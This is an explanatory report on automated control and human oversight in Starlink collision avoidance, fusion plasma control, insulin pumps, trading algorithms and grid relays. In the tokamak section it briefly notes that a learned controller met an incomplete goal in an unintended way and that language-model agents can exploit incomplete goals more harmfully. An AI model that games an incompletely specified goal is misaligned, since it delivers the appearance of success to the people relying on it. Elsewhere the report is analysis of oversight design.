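Hejduk and colleagues, who include SpaceX engineers, give the clearest account of how Starlink divides the work. On the ground, SpaceX plans the path each satellite should follow and sends the satellite the Space Force's warnings. SpaceX asks for warnings about a wide region around each path, so that they also include objects the satellite might meet if it moved.

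About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. It plans any burns it needs to stay in its assigned place, then checks the resulting path against the collision warnings. If the risk is too high, it revises the plan until the path is safe enough. It then carries out the plan and reports the details to the ground. The routine plan is fixed twelve hours before a burn. After that, only the collision-avoidance software can change it.

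The satellite can also turn edge-on to the approaching object. SpaceX (2022) calls this "ducking" and says it cuts the probability of collision by a factor of four to ten.

People set the threshold and decide how to treat special cases. For crewed space stations, they plan paths weeks ahead around a zone that extends 1,000 kilometres in front of and behind the station, according to SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022). Staff are on call at all hours to talk to other operators, and they can order a satellite not to move if the other operator prefers to move its own.

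In 2019, when the fleet was small, controllers also double-checked the satellites' decisions. SpaceX's 2026 report gives no figure for manoeuvres that people review or stop. A single reviewer would have 76 seconds for each manoeuvre, so people probably supervise the system rather than approve every decision.

The software comes closer to the definition of an AI agent than TCAS or Auto GCAS do, because it compares possible plans and revises them as forecasts change. But engineers chose its threshold, and SpaceX's descriptions do not mention learning from experience.

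SpaceX also cites speed as a reason to automate these decisions. In late 2025, another operator's satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other operator's satellite manoeuvred without notice and cut the distance to about 60 metres. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, cameras on other Starlink satellites detected the change, and the threatened satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX says that waiting for human approval might have prevented this.

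That seems doubtful for a single encounter, since an analyst on call could approve a plan in much less than the remaining four hours. Checking for conjunctions only every eight hours would have been far more dangerous. Human approval becomes impractical when more than a thousand plans a day need it.

### A small risk taken 200,000 times

Starlink satellites now move if the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, or if they fail additional tests based on the miss distance. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher. At the 1-in-18,000 risk in the example, a Starlink satellite would move, while ESA would wait for better data.

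To see why a large fleet needs a lower threshold, suppose that every encounter has the same probability p of ending in a collision, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of surviving one is 1 − p. The chance of surviving all N is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Risk accepted each time | 20 encounters | 200,000 encounters | 1,000,000 encounters |
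|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 86% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 18% | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.0006% | 6% | 26% |

An operator with 20 satellites, each facing one serious encounter a year, can reasonably accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 each time. If Starlink accepted that risk 200,000 times, it could expect about 20 collisions.

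These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The table is too pessimistic about manoeuvres, which usually leave much less risk than the threshold allows, but it omits the risk from encounters below the threshold, which trigger no manoeuvre. Encounters also aren't fully independent, since a solar storm makes forecasts worse for the whole fleet at once, and one satellite's manoeuvre can create a conjunction for another.

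Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, makes a similar calculation in an interview for *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026). He estimates that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and expects Starlink's lifetime total to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. The formula then gives a 63% chance of at least one collision. That chance is probably too high, because one in a million is more than three times the risk at which Starlink satellites now start to move. Even so, the calculation supports Miehling and colleagues' worry that the risks of many low-risk decisions add up.

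The harm from one collision is also hard to limit, because the debris can hit other satellites. SpaceX reduces this danger by flying its satellites below 600 kilometres, where drag removes debris within about five or six years. At higher altitudes, debris can stay up for decades or centuries.

### Fuel, needless moves and missing data

A low threshold means many manoeuvres turn out to be unnecessary. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts", which uses up fuel and shortens their working lives. A manoeuvre can also interrupt a satellite's work. At ESA, each one takes hours of staff time and may lead to lost scientific observations. Starlink satellites plan their own manoeuvres, so SpaceX can move them even when the risk of collision is much lower.

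The number of manoeuvres is a poor measure of how dangerous orbit has become. A fleet of nearly 1,700 Starlink satellites made just over 2,000 manoeuvres in the six months to May 2021, SpaceNews reported. Five years later, the fleet was between six and seven times as large and made about 100 times as many. But SpaceX's threshold for manoeuvring in 2022 was a collision risk of 1 in 100,000, about 33 times today's. De Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered its threshold in the six months to May 2025, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from more crowded orbits.

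Doubling the number of satellites roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide, because n satellites form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Sgobba wants companies to tell regulators before launch how many manoeuvres they expect to make and whether their satellites carry enough fuel.

In the six months to May 2026, SpaceX recorded 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk of collision as intended. In 19 of them, forecasts of the other object's path were inaccurate, inconsistent or too late. Many of these objects were debris or dead satellites that radar had tracked poorly, and five were new satellites that operators had not yet tracked or screened properly. In the other three, an outage at the website that distributes warnings delayed them.

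SpaceX also complains that some operators share impossible flight paths or overstate their certainty. In the earlier example, if an operator reported an uncertainty of 100 metres when it was really 200, a 1-in-18,000 risk would look like 1 in 54 million, so a satellite could follow its rule correctly and still fail to avoid a real danger.

Many satellite operators share no flight-path data. In six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that Chinese and Russian operators are among the most secretive, although some in the United States, Europe and Japan also withhold their data.

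Other operators have a similar problem with Starlink. Its satellites typically settle an avoidance plan only about five hours before the burn, so an operator who checks every eight hours may not learn of it in time. SpaceX now publishes updated paths every hour, and its free screening service usually returns results in under a minute. Other operators have to submit their own paths to use the service fully.

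### Who moves when both can

No general rule determines which of two working satellites must give way, but Starlink's move by default. Under an agreement with NASA, Starlink satellites avoid NASA's, and NASA's stay on course so that the two don't steer into each other. When another operator's satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, that operator is usually responsible early on and Starlink takes over closer to the encounter, so Starlink still has time to move if the other operator fails to act.

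Once several fleets are automated, one fleet can't take responsibility for avoiding every collision. Hejduk and colleagues warn that two satellites could each make an avoidance manoeuvre without data on the other's plans, and steer into each other. Even if only one operator has agreed to make avoidance manoeuvres, the other's satellite might make a routine correction at the wrong moment.

NASA and SpaceX designed a trial using Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that fly near Starlink and also plan their own manoeuvres. Both operators send planned paths to a shared computer on the ground, which checks them within a minute. If it finds that two satellites may pass dangerously close to each other, either operator can claim responsibility for moving or refuse it, and if one refuses, the other knows to act.

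The designers decided against accepting only paths that caused no conflict with those already submitted, because this would put the burden on whoever updated their path last, and operators could avoid moving by updating less often. They also rejected a central authority that would assign responsibility, since operators would have to reveal private details and countries would be unlikely to obey it. Instead, regulators can check the records afterwards. An operator that can decide later than the others could still wait until someone else has to move.

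NASA reports that in the trial, Starling claimed responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and flew the manoeuvre itself. The plan was for people to monitor the system, stop it if necessary, and handle any serious collision risk themselves. The successful manoeuvre shows that the exchange can work between two cooperative operators, but it doesn't show how often the exchange would fail with many operators.

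In *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, Oktenli (2026) argues that crossing a collision-probability threshold should not by itself authorise a satellite to move. Operators should approve small, reversible adjustments in advance. Larger moves, and cases where another operator's intentions are unclear, should require better evidence, coordination or a person's approval. A machine should also have less authority when its data are poor, even if time is running out.

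Satellite operators often have enough time to consult each other, and SpaceX did so hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026, or a few times a day. But it also had 164,000 close approaches after unannounced manoeuvres, or about 900 a day. Referring all of these to people would bring back the workload that automation removed. For most of them, people would have to choose a safe response in advance, which Oktenli's proposal also allows.

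## Fusion plasma and insulin: steering towards a measured target

A feedback controller continually measures how far something is from its target and makes a small correction, whereas each satellite manoeuvre is a separate decision. Fusion machines need such controllers because nobody could calculate the corrections in time. People with diabetes could calculate their own insulin corrections, but they need too many to work them all out by hand.

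The most common type is the PID controller. Its correction u depends on the error e, the gap between the measurement and the target:

u = K_P e + K_I ∫ e dt + K_D de/dt

A PID controller is a fixed rule with three terms, which respond to the current error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune a constant for each term. Conventional fusion machines and some insulin pumps use PID controllers.

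### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. The plasma carries a large electric current, so magnetic coils around the vessel can push, pull and stretch it. Stretching it vertically helps it keep its heat but also makes it unstable. If the plasma drifts slightly upwards, the field that stretches it pulls it further up. Without correction, a small displacement z₀ grows as

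z(t) = z₀ e^(γt)

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) controlled a plasma in which displacements had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second. At that rate, a displacement of 1 millimetre grows to 4 millimetres in one millisecond and to 20 centimetres in less than four. Four milliseconds is about a fiftieth of a person's simple reaction time.

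The 19 control coils in TCV, the Swiss research tokamak in this experiment, also interfere with one another. Changing the current in one induces currents in the others and in the metal vessel, and may change the plasma's shape as well as its position. Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance, then add separate PID controllers for the plasma's height, radial position and current. Many machines have another control loop for shape. This usually works well, but each new shape takes a lot of design work.

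### A controller trained in simulation

Degrave and colleagues, at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced these controllers with a single neural network. Ten thousand times a second, it took in 92 magnetic and electrical readings, along with the targets, and set the voltages of all 19 coils. The network had to be small because it had only 50 millionths of a second for each calculation.

The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Training ran on 5,000 copies of a simulator and usually took one to three days. The researchers varied the simulated plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current distribution, much as Lockheed Martin's engineers varied the simulated physics for their missile-evasion agents.

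The reward combined scores between 0 and 1 for goals such as current, position and shape. With a plain average, the controller could neglect one goal and make up for it on another, so the researchers gave extra weight to the worst scores. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, use this formula for the same purpose:

R = Σ w_k r_k, where w_k = e^(−5r_k) / Σ e^(−5r_j)

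Here r_k is the score for goal k and w_k is its weight. Suppose a controller scores 0.9 for current and 0.3 for shape. The average is 0.6, but R is only 0.33. Raising the shape score to 0.4 lifts R to 0.44, but raising the current score to 1.0 doesn't increase R.

The network ran on the real TCV without further training. In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network. The researchers wanted to keep the plasma's boundary within 2 centimetres of its target and its current within 5,000 amps. In the first test, the typical errors were 0.75 centimetres and 620 amps. The same method produced several other plasma shapes that physicists are studying and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds.

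Degrave and colleagues think that existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas too, though with far more engineering work. Learning mainly saved design time, and these results don't show that the task needs a learned controller. The network stayed fixed during each experiment, so, like ACAS X, it falls short of full functional agency.

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues acknowledged that learned controllers still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional ones, including lasting errors and slow training for new tasks. They reduced these problems in further experiments on TCV. By October 2026, according to Adishchev and colleagues, researchers had demonstrated learned magnetic control on five tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D in San Diego, and EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China.

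Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, describe a test in which the plasma received more heating than the reference plasma used in training. The controller kept the plasma's centre in place but supplied too little coil current, and the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. After the team changed how the training simulator handled pressure, later versions of the controller kept the edge within about 1.5 centimetres of its target, even as the heating varied.

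In the newest work, Adishchev and colleagues trained one controller to take a simulated EAST plasma from a small early state, touching the inner wall, to a larger shape clear of it. The controller formed the final shape in 86% of 1,024 tests and still held it at the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. For the highest target currents, the share still holding the shape at the end fell to 28%, although the machine may be unable to reach some of those targets without extra heating. The controller is for planning experiments, so a failure wastes only computer time.

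### Steering away from an instability

A plasma can also develop a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, and heat escapes. This can lead to a disruption, in which the machine suddenly loses control of the plasma, whose energy goes into the walls. Conventional controllers respond only after a tear has started.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to prevent tears on DIII-D. They first used data from past experiments to train a neural network that predicts the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of a tear 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller then practised on this network instead of a physics simulator. It could change the power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. Its reward was

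R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is a measure of pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of a tear, and k is the limit the researchers chose. Suppose k is 0.5. A setting with a pressure of 2.0 and a likelihood of 0.4 earns 2.0. Raising the pressure to 2.4 and the likelihood to 0.6 earns −0.1. The controller therefore learns to seek high pressure only while the predicted risk stays below the limit.

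With k at 0.5, the plasma lasted until its planned end. All but one of the session's plasmas had disrupted before the team started using the learned controller, and only two did afterwards. The result is promising, but the session was small and the team didn't assign the two methods at random.

One of those two disruptions happened because the operators had set a minimum beam power, which the controller had never encountered in training. The minimum was meant to stop the plasma from dropping into a state that holds heat less well. The researchers had set k at a very cautious 0.2, so the controller kept cutting the power and often reached the minimum. About 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the model predicted a tear and the controller tried to cut the power again, but the minimum prevented this and the plasma disrupted. A controller trained with the minimum in place might have changed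 the plasma's shape sooner or kept some power in reserve.

DIII-D now has a common system, called PACMAN, for running several learned models together. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with it. In one, a learned model estimates the probability of a tear, and a simple rule determines the response. Above 10%, one microwave heater turns towards the layer where the tear would form; above 20%, a second joins it, and so on. According to *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (2025), the method prevented tears in conditions that had previously been unstable.

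Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that the model predicted a tear about 200 milliseconds ahead in one experiment. PACMAN typically needs 20 milliseconds per cycle, so it can respond about ten times before the tear. Andy Rothstein says in gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026) that a focused human operator responds "on the order of seconds".

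It may be hard to do the same in a power plant. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) points out that the learned tearing control on DIII-D relied on continuous, detailed measurements of density, temperature, rotation and pressure. Neutrons from the fusion reactions would probably destroy many of the sensors inside a power plant's vessel.

### What protects the tokamak

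Degrave and colleagues trained their controller to avoid disruptions but could not guarantee that it would. For machines that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic cut-off.

PACMAN puts a minimum and maximum on every command. If an essential sensor fails, the controller that depends on it sends no command, and if two controllers give conflicting commands, neither takes effect. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad command, and suggest adding a planned shutdown. The F-16's ground-avoidance system also does nothing when its data are poor, but a pilot is usually flying the aircraft.

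Another safeguard is to give the learned part of the controller less authority. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) used a neural network on the TCV tokamak only to propose coil currents. Conventional controllers set the voltages, kept the plasma from drifting and enforced the machine's limits. This arrangement has much the same purpose as run-time assurance.

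If control fails, the machine has to shut the plasma down safely. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 3–4% of routine experiments at JET, a large European tokamak, ended in disruptions. The paper gives the warning time needed for a safe shutdown as 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is too short for a person to approve the shutdown. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) describes a system that triggers protective action directly from the prediction.

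People choose the targets and limits before each experiment and can change them before the next. On a small tokamak, a controller's mistake may ruin no more than one short experiment. But Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France. So a good record on small machines doesn't show that the risk is limited on large ones.

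### Insulin every five minutes

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into cells. Without enough insulin, blood glucose stays high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Too much insulin can make glucose so low that the person has a seizure or loses consciousness. The usual target range for blood glucose is 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and readings below 3.0 are dangerous.

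An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump. The sensor sits under the skin and typically sends a reading every five minutes. Control-IQ, a widely used system, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, then raises, lowers or stops the background supply of insulin. It can also give a correction dose if the forecast is above 10.0 mmol/L, but no more than once an hour and only 60% of the calculated amount.

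A standard calculation for a correction dose is

dose = (glucose − target) / sensitivity − active insulin

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and active insulin is what remains from earlier doses. Suppose the sensor reads 14 mmol/L, the target is 6, one unit lowers glucose by 2, and 1.5 units are still active. The full dose is (14 − 6) / 2 − 1.5 = 2.5 units, and 60% of that is 1.5 units.

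Suppose the sensor is wrong and the true level is 9. The active insulin alone would bring it to 6. The full dose would take it to 1, which could be fatal, while the reduced dose would take it to 3. The limit leaves time for another reading or for the person to notice symptoms. But the pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered, and that insulin keeps working for several hours.

A sensor that reports every five minutes lets the algorithm adjust the dose up to 288 times a day, including 96 times during eight hours of sleep. A person who spent one minute on each decision would need nearly five hours a day. People who inject insulin usually make only a handful of dosing decisions a day. They could do any one of the algorithm's calculations, so the reason to automate them is how often they must be repeated rather than how quickly each must be done.

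Some of these systems come closer to the definition of an AI agent than the tokamak network does. CamAPS HX, from researchers in Cambridge, is an optimiser with a fairly simple model that predicts how insulin will affect glucose, but it adjusts that model as it learns how the user responds.

### What the trials found

*New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises a six-month trial that randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or over to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without full automation. The Control-IQ group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, an extra 2.4 hours a day, while the other group stayed at 59%. The Control-IQ group also spent less time with low glucose. Neither group had any severe lows, but one Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin.

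Control-IQ users still have to announce meals to the system. Food can raise glucose before insulin has had much effect, so a system that waits for the sensor to detect a meal responds late. According to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, most commercial systems depend on these announcements, but people often misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal or forget to enter them. Researchers have therefore tested systems that don't need announcements.

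| Participants | Duration | Time in range, no meal announcements | Time in range, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 adolescents, type 1 | 3 days per method | 80–83% for all three methods | The other two methods used meal announcements |
| 26 adults, type 2, on dialysis | 20 days per treatment | 57% | 43% with usual insulin treatment |
| 26 adults, type 2 | 8 weeks per treatment | 66% | 32% with usual insulin treatment |

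*Fully closed-loop systems* describes the trial with adolescents, which took place at a residential camp. The participants spent three days entering the amount of carbohydrate in each meal, three days giving a rougher description and three days entering nothing. Their glucose stayed in the target range for a similar share of the time under all three approaches. On average, it was below 3.0 mmol/L for 0.72% of the time, or about ten minutes a day, and nobody had a serious adverse event. But the trial was too small and too short to show that entering meal information makes no difference.

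People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reports that those on dialysis had glucose below 3.9 mmol/L for a median of 0.12% of the time with automation and 0.17% without it. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* adds that one person had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the automated period, but while the algorithm wasn't running. Most participants spent less time managing their diabetes.

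The largest gain in the table comes from *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*. Automation raised time in range by about 35 percentage points, or eight and a half hours a day, but these participants were in range for less than a third of the day on their usual treatment. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* notes that people with the highest glucose at the start tend to improve most, and warns against comparing devices across trials. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found an average gain of 22 percentage points.

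The evidence that automation improves glucose control is strong. The evidence that it works without meal announcements in type 1 diabetes is weaker, because the trial in the table tested this for only three days per participant.

### What makes a metric clear

A plasma's position is a direct metric because it is what the controller has to get right. A plasma that drifts too far hits the wall. No sensor on TCV measures the boundary directly, but software calculates it from magnetic readings, typically to within about 1 centimetre. That is accurate enough for a 2-centimetre tolerance, and the readings arrive quickly enough to judge the last correction.

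Glucose is a proxy for health, and even a perfect reading would not show whether a person's eyes and kidneys will be healthy in 20 years. The reading is also delayed, because a sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags several minutes behind glucose in the blood. If blood glucose is falling by 0.1 mmol/L a minute and the lag is ten minutes, the sensor will read 4.9 mmol/L when the blood is already at 3.9.

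Average glucose is a good but incomplete measure of success in treating diabetes. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which reported in 1993, followed 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes for an average of six and a half years. Intensive treatment to lower glucose cut the risk of developing diabetic eye disease by 76%, but it also made episodes of severely low blood glucose about three times as common.

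Time in range has a similar weakness. Someone who spends 70% of the day in range and 30% slightly above it has the same score as someone who spends 70% in range, 25% above it and 5% below 3.0 mmol/L. The second person has 72 minutes of dangerous lows a day. Trials therefore need to report lows separately, and a dosing algorithm needs to penalize them much more heavily than mild highs.

Whether a metric is direct also depends on what people want from it. When Degrave and colleagues set their network to control only the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This solved the task they had set very well, but it would have failed a physicist who wanted a stretched plasma that keeps its heat. Language-model agents can exploit incomplete goals in more harmful ways.

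The likelihood of a tear is a model's prediction, so it is a less direct measure than the plasma's position. Seo and colleagues calculated that a 10% error in measuring the plasma's density could change the predicted likelihood by 20% on average. They also used the same model to train the controller and to estimate afterwards how well it had kept the risk down. Whether the plasma disrupted is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model.

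### What the patient still decides

Most users of automated insulin systems still have to announce meals. They may also need to raise their glucose target before exercise, because exercise can strengthen insulin's effect, and change their treatment when they are ill. They and their doctors choose the settings the algorithm relies on. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump typically returns to a preset background rate, and the user has to manage the rest of the dosing.

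An insulin pump can lower glucose but can't raise it, so a person whose glucose falls too low still has to eat sugar. Some experimental systems also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* cites an analysis of 17 short trials in which these systems did not significantly increase time in the target glucose range compared with automated systems that delivered only insulin.

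Users also have to notice when the sensor is wrong. In November 2025, Abbott warned that about 3 million of its glucose sensors in the United States might give false low readings. It had received reports worldwide of more than 700 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. An automated pump given such readings would hold back insulin the person needed, and its record could show low glucose while the real level was rising. Someone who feels unwell and doubts the reading can check it with a finger-prick blood test and switch the automation off.

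## Markets and power grids: when fast local decisions add up

Machines that trade in the same market or supply the same power grid change one another's measurements, whereas an insulin pump's decisions affect one person and don't change what any other pump measures. When one program sells shares, the price falls for all the others, and some of them may be programmed to sell when that happens.

This feedback can turn a small disturbance into a large one. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1%, and each fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall g times as large. The total fall is

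1% × (1 + g + g² + …) = 1% / (1 − g), if g is below 1

If g is 0.5, the price falls by 2% in total, and if g is 0.9, it falls by 10%. If g is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the selling continues until something interrupts it.

The value of g depends on how many programs react, how similar their rules are and how many buyers remain. The owner of one program can't see most of this, even after testing it carefully and capping its losses. In a market, one machine's decision can cause the next, whereas Starlink's small risks would add up even if every encounter were independent.

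### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in a report that September. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints their summary.

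The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled traders, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had traded partly by hand and used programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

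The program followed a fixed rule that used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Many of its first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, but they traded nearly 140,000. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster. For example, if 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 4,500. If high-frequency traders then double the volume by passing contracts among themselves, it sells 9,000, although no new long-term buyer has appeared.

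The E-Mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of their morning level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling, and sold about 40,000 contracts in the six minutes after the pause, compared with about 35,000 in the 13 minutes before it. Its selling was therefore not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned.

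Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to stop after extreme price moves so that staff could check for bad data or a disaster they hadn't heard about. Each pause was prudent, but together the pauses removed many buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could cover only a few securities. Some orders to sell at any price met only placeholder offers to buy, which market makers had posted far below the real price to satisfy a rule, so some shares sold for as little as a penny. Most prices had recovered by 3:00 p.m. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. level.

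Researchers still disagree about the cause. The fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2017 that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by trading as they usually did. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps futures and share prices in line.

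In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, a form of deception in which a trader places large orders he means to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later examined the order data and judged it very unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash. Whatever the cause, the regulators' timeline shows that ordinary programs following their own rules made the crash much deeper.

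### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own software, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest what was left. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once activated the old code, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old code kept sending small orders even after the customers' orders were complete.

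To fill 212 orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Unlike in a car emergency, people had plenty of time to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen gave no alarms, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

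Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading, and they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have been far cheaper.

### Why protective relays act so quickly

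A protective relay measures the current or voltage at a piece of electrical equipment and opens a switch if the reading is dangerous. It usually follows a fixed rule with a threshold and a time delay. A short circuit can raise the current to 20 times its normal level. Because heating grows with the square of the current, the equipment then heats up 400 times as fast, and a tenth of a second produces as much heat as 40 seconds of normal use. No person could react in time, so engineers have left these decisions to relays for more than a century.

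Excessive voltage is also dangerous because it can break down insulation. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) gives typical settings from technical standards: a plant disconnects after one second at 10% above normal voltage, or after 0.16 seconds at 20% above.

The relay protects the plant, which its owner can usually reconnect later with little harm. But disconnecting a plant also changes the voltage for its neighbours.

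### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises it.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded power lines produce it and raise the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a solar farm producing 100 megawatts (MW) absorbs 20 units. If its output halves, it absorbs only 10, even if the voltage is already too high and more absorption is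 needed to lower it.

In the half-hour before the blackout, power flows across the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, which also raised the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, voltages began to climb at 12:32:00, when large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Some small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators couldn't see, also switched themselves off before the larger disconnections.

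| Time | What disconnected | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France | – |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France | – |

Each lost plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and made more plants disconnect. The first two events in the table were 19 seconds apart, and the next two were only about one second apart. Operators still had reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, in reserve. At 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some when the swings made the voltage dip. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time.

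Some relays acted too early. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules for staying connected. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, some plants disconnected without delay, using voltage readings taken away from the point where they joined the grid. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that the transformer near Granada disconnected when the main grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV), within the usual European limit of 420 kV. The voltage on the plant's side may have been higher relative to its limit, since EPRI, a US power research institute, notes that fast changes on the 400 kV grid caused excessive voltage on the 220 kV equipment connected to it.

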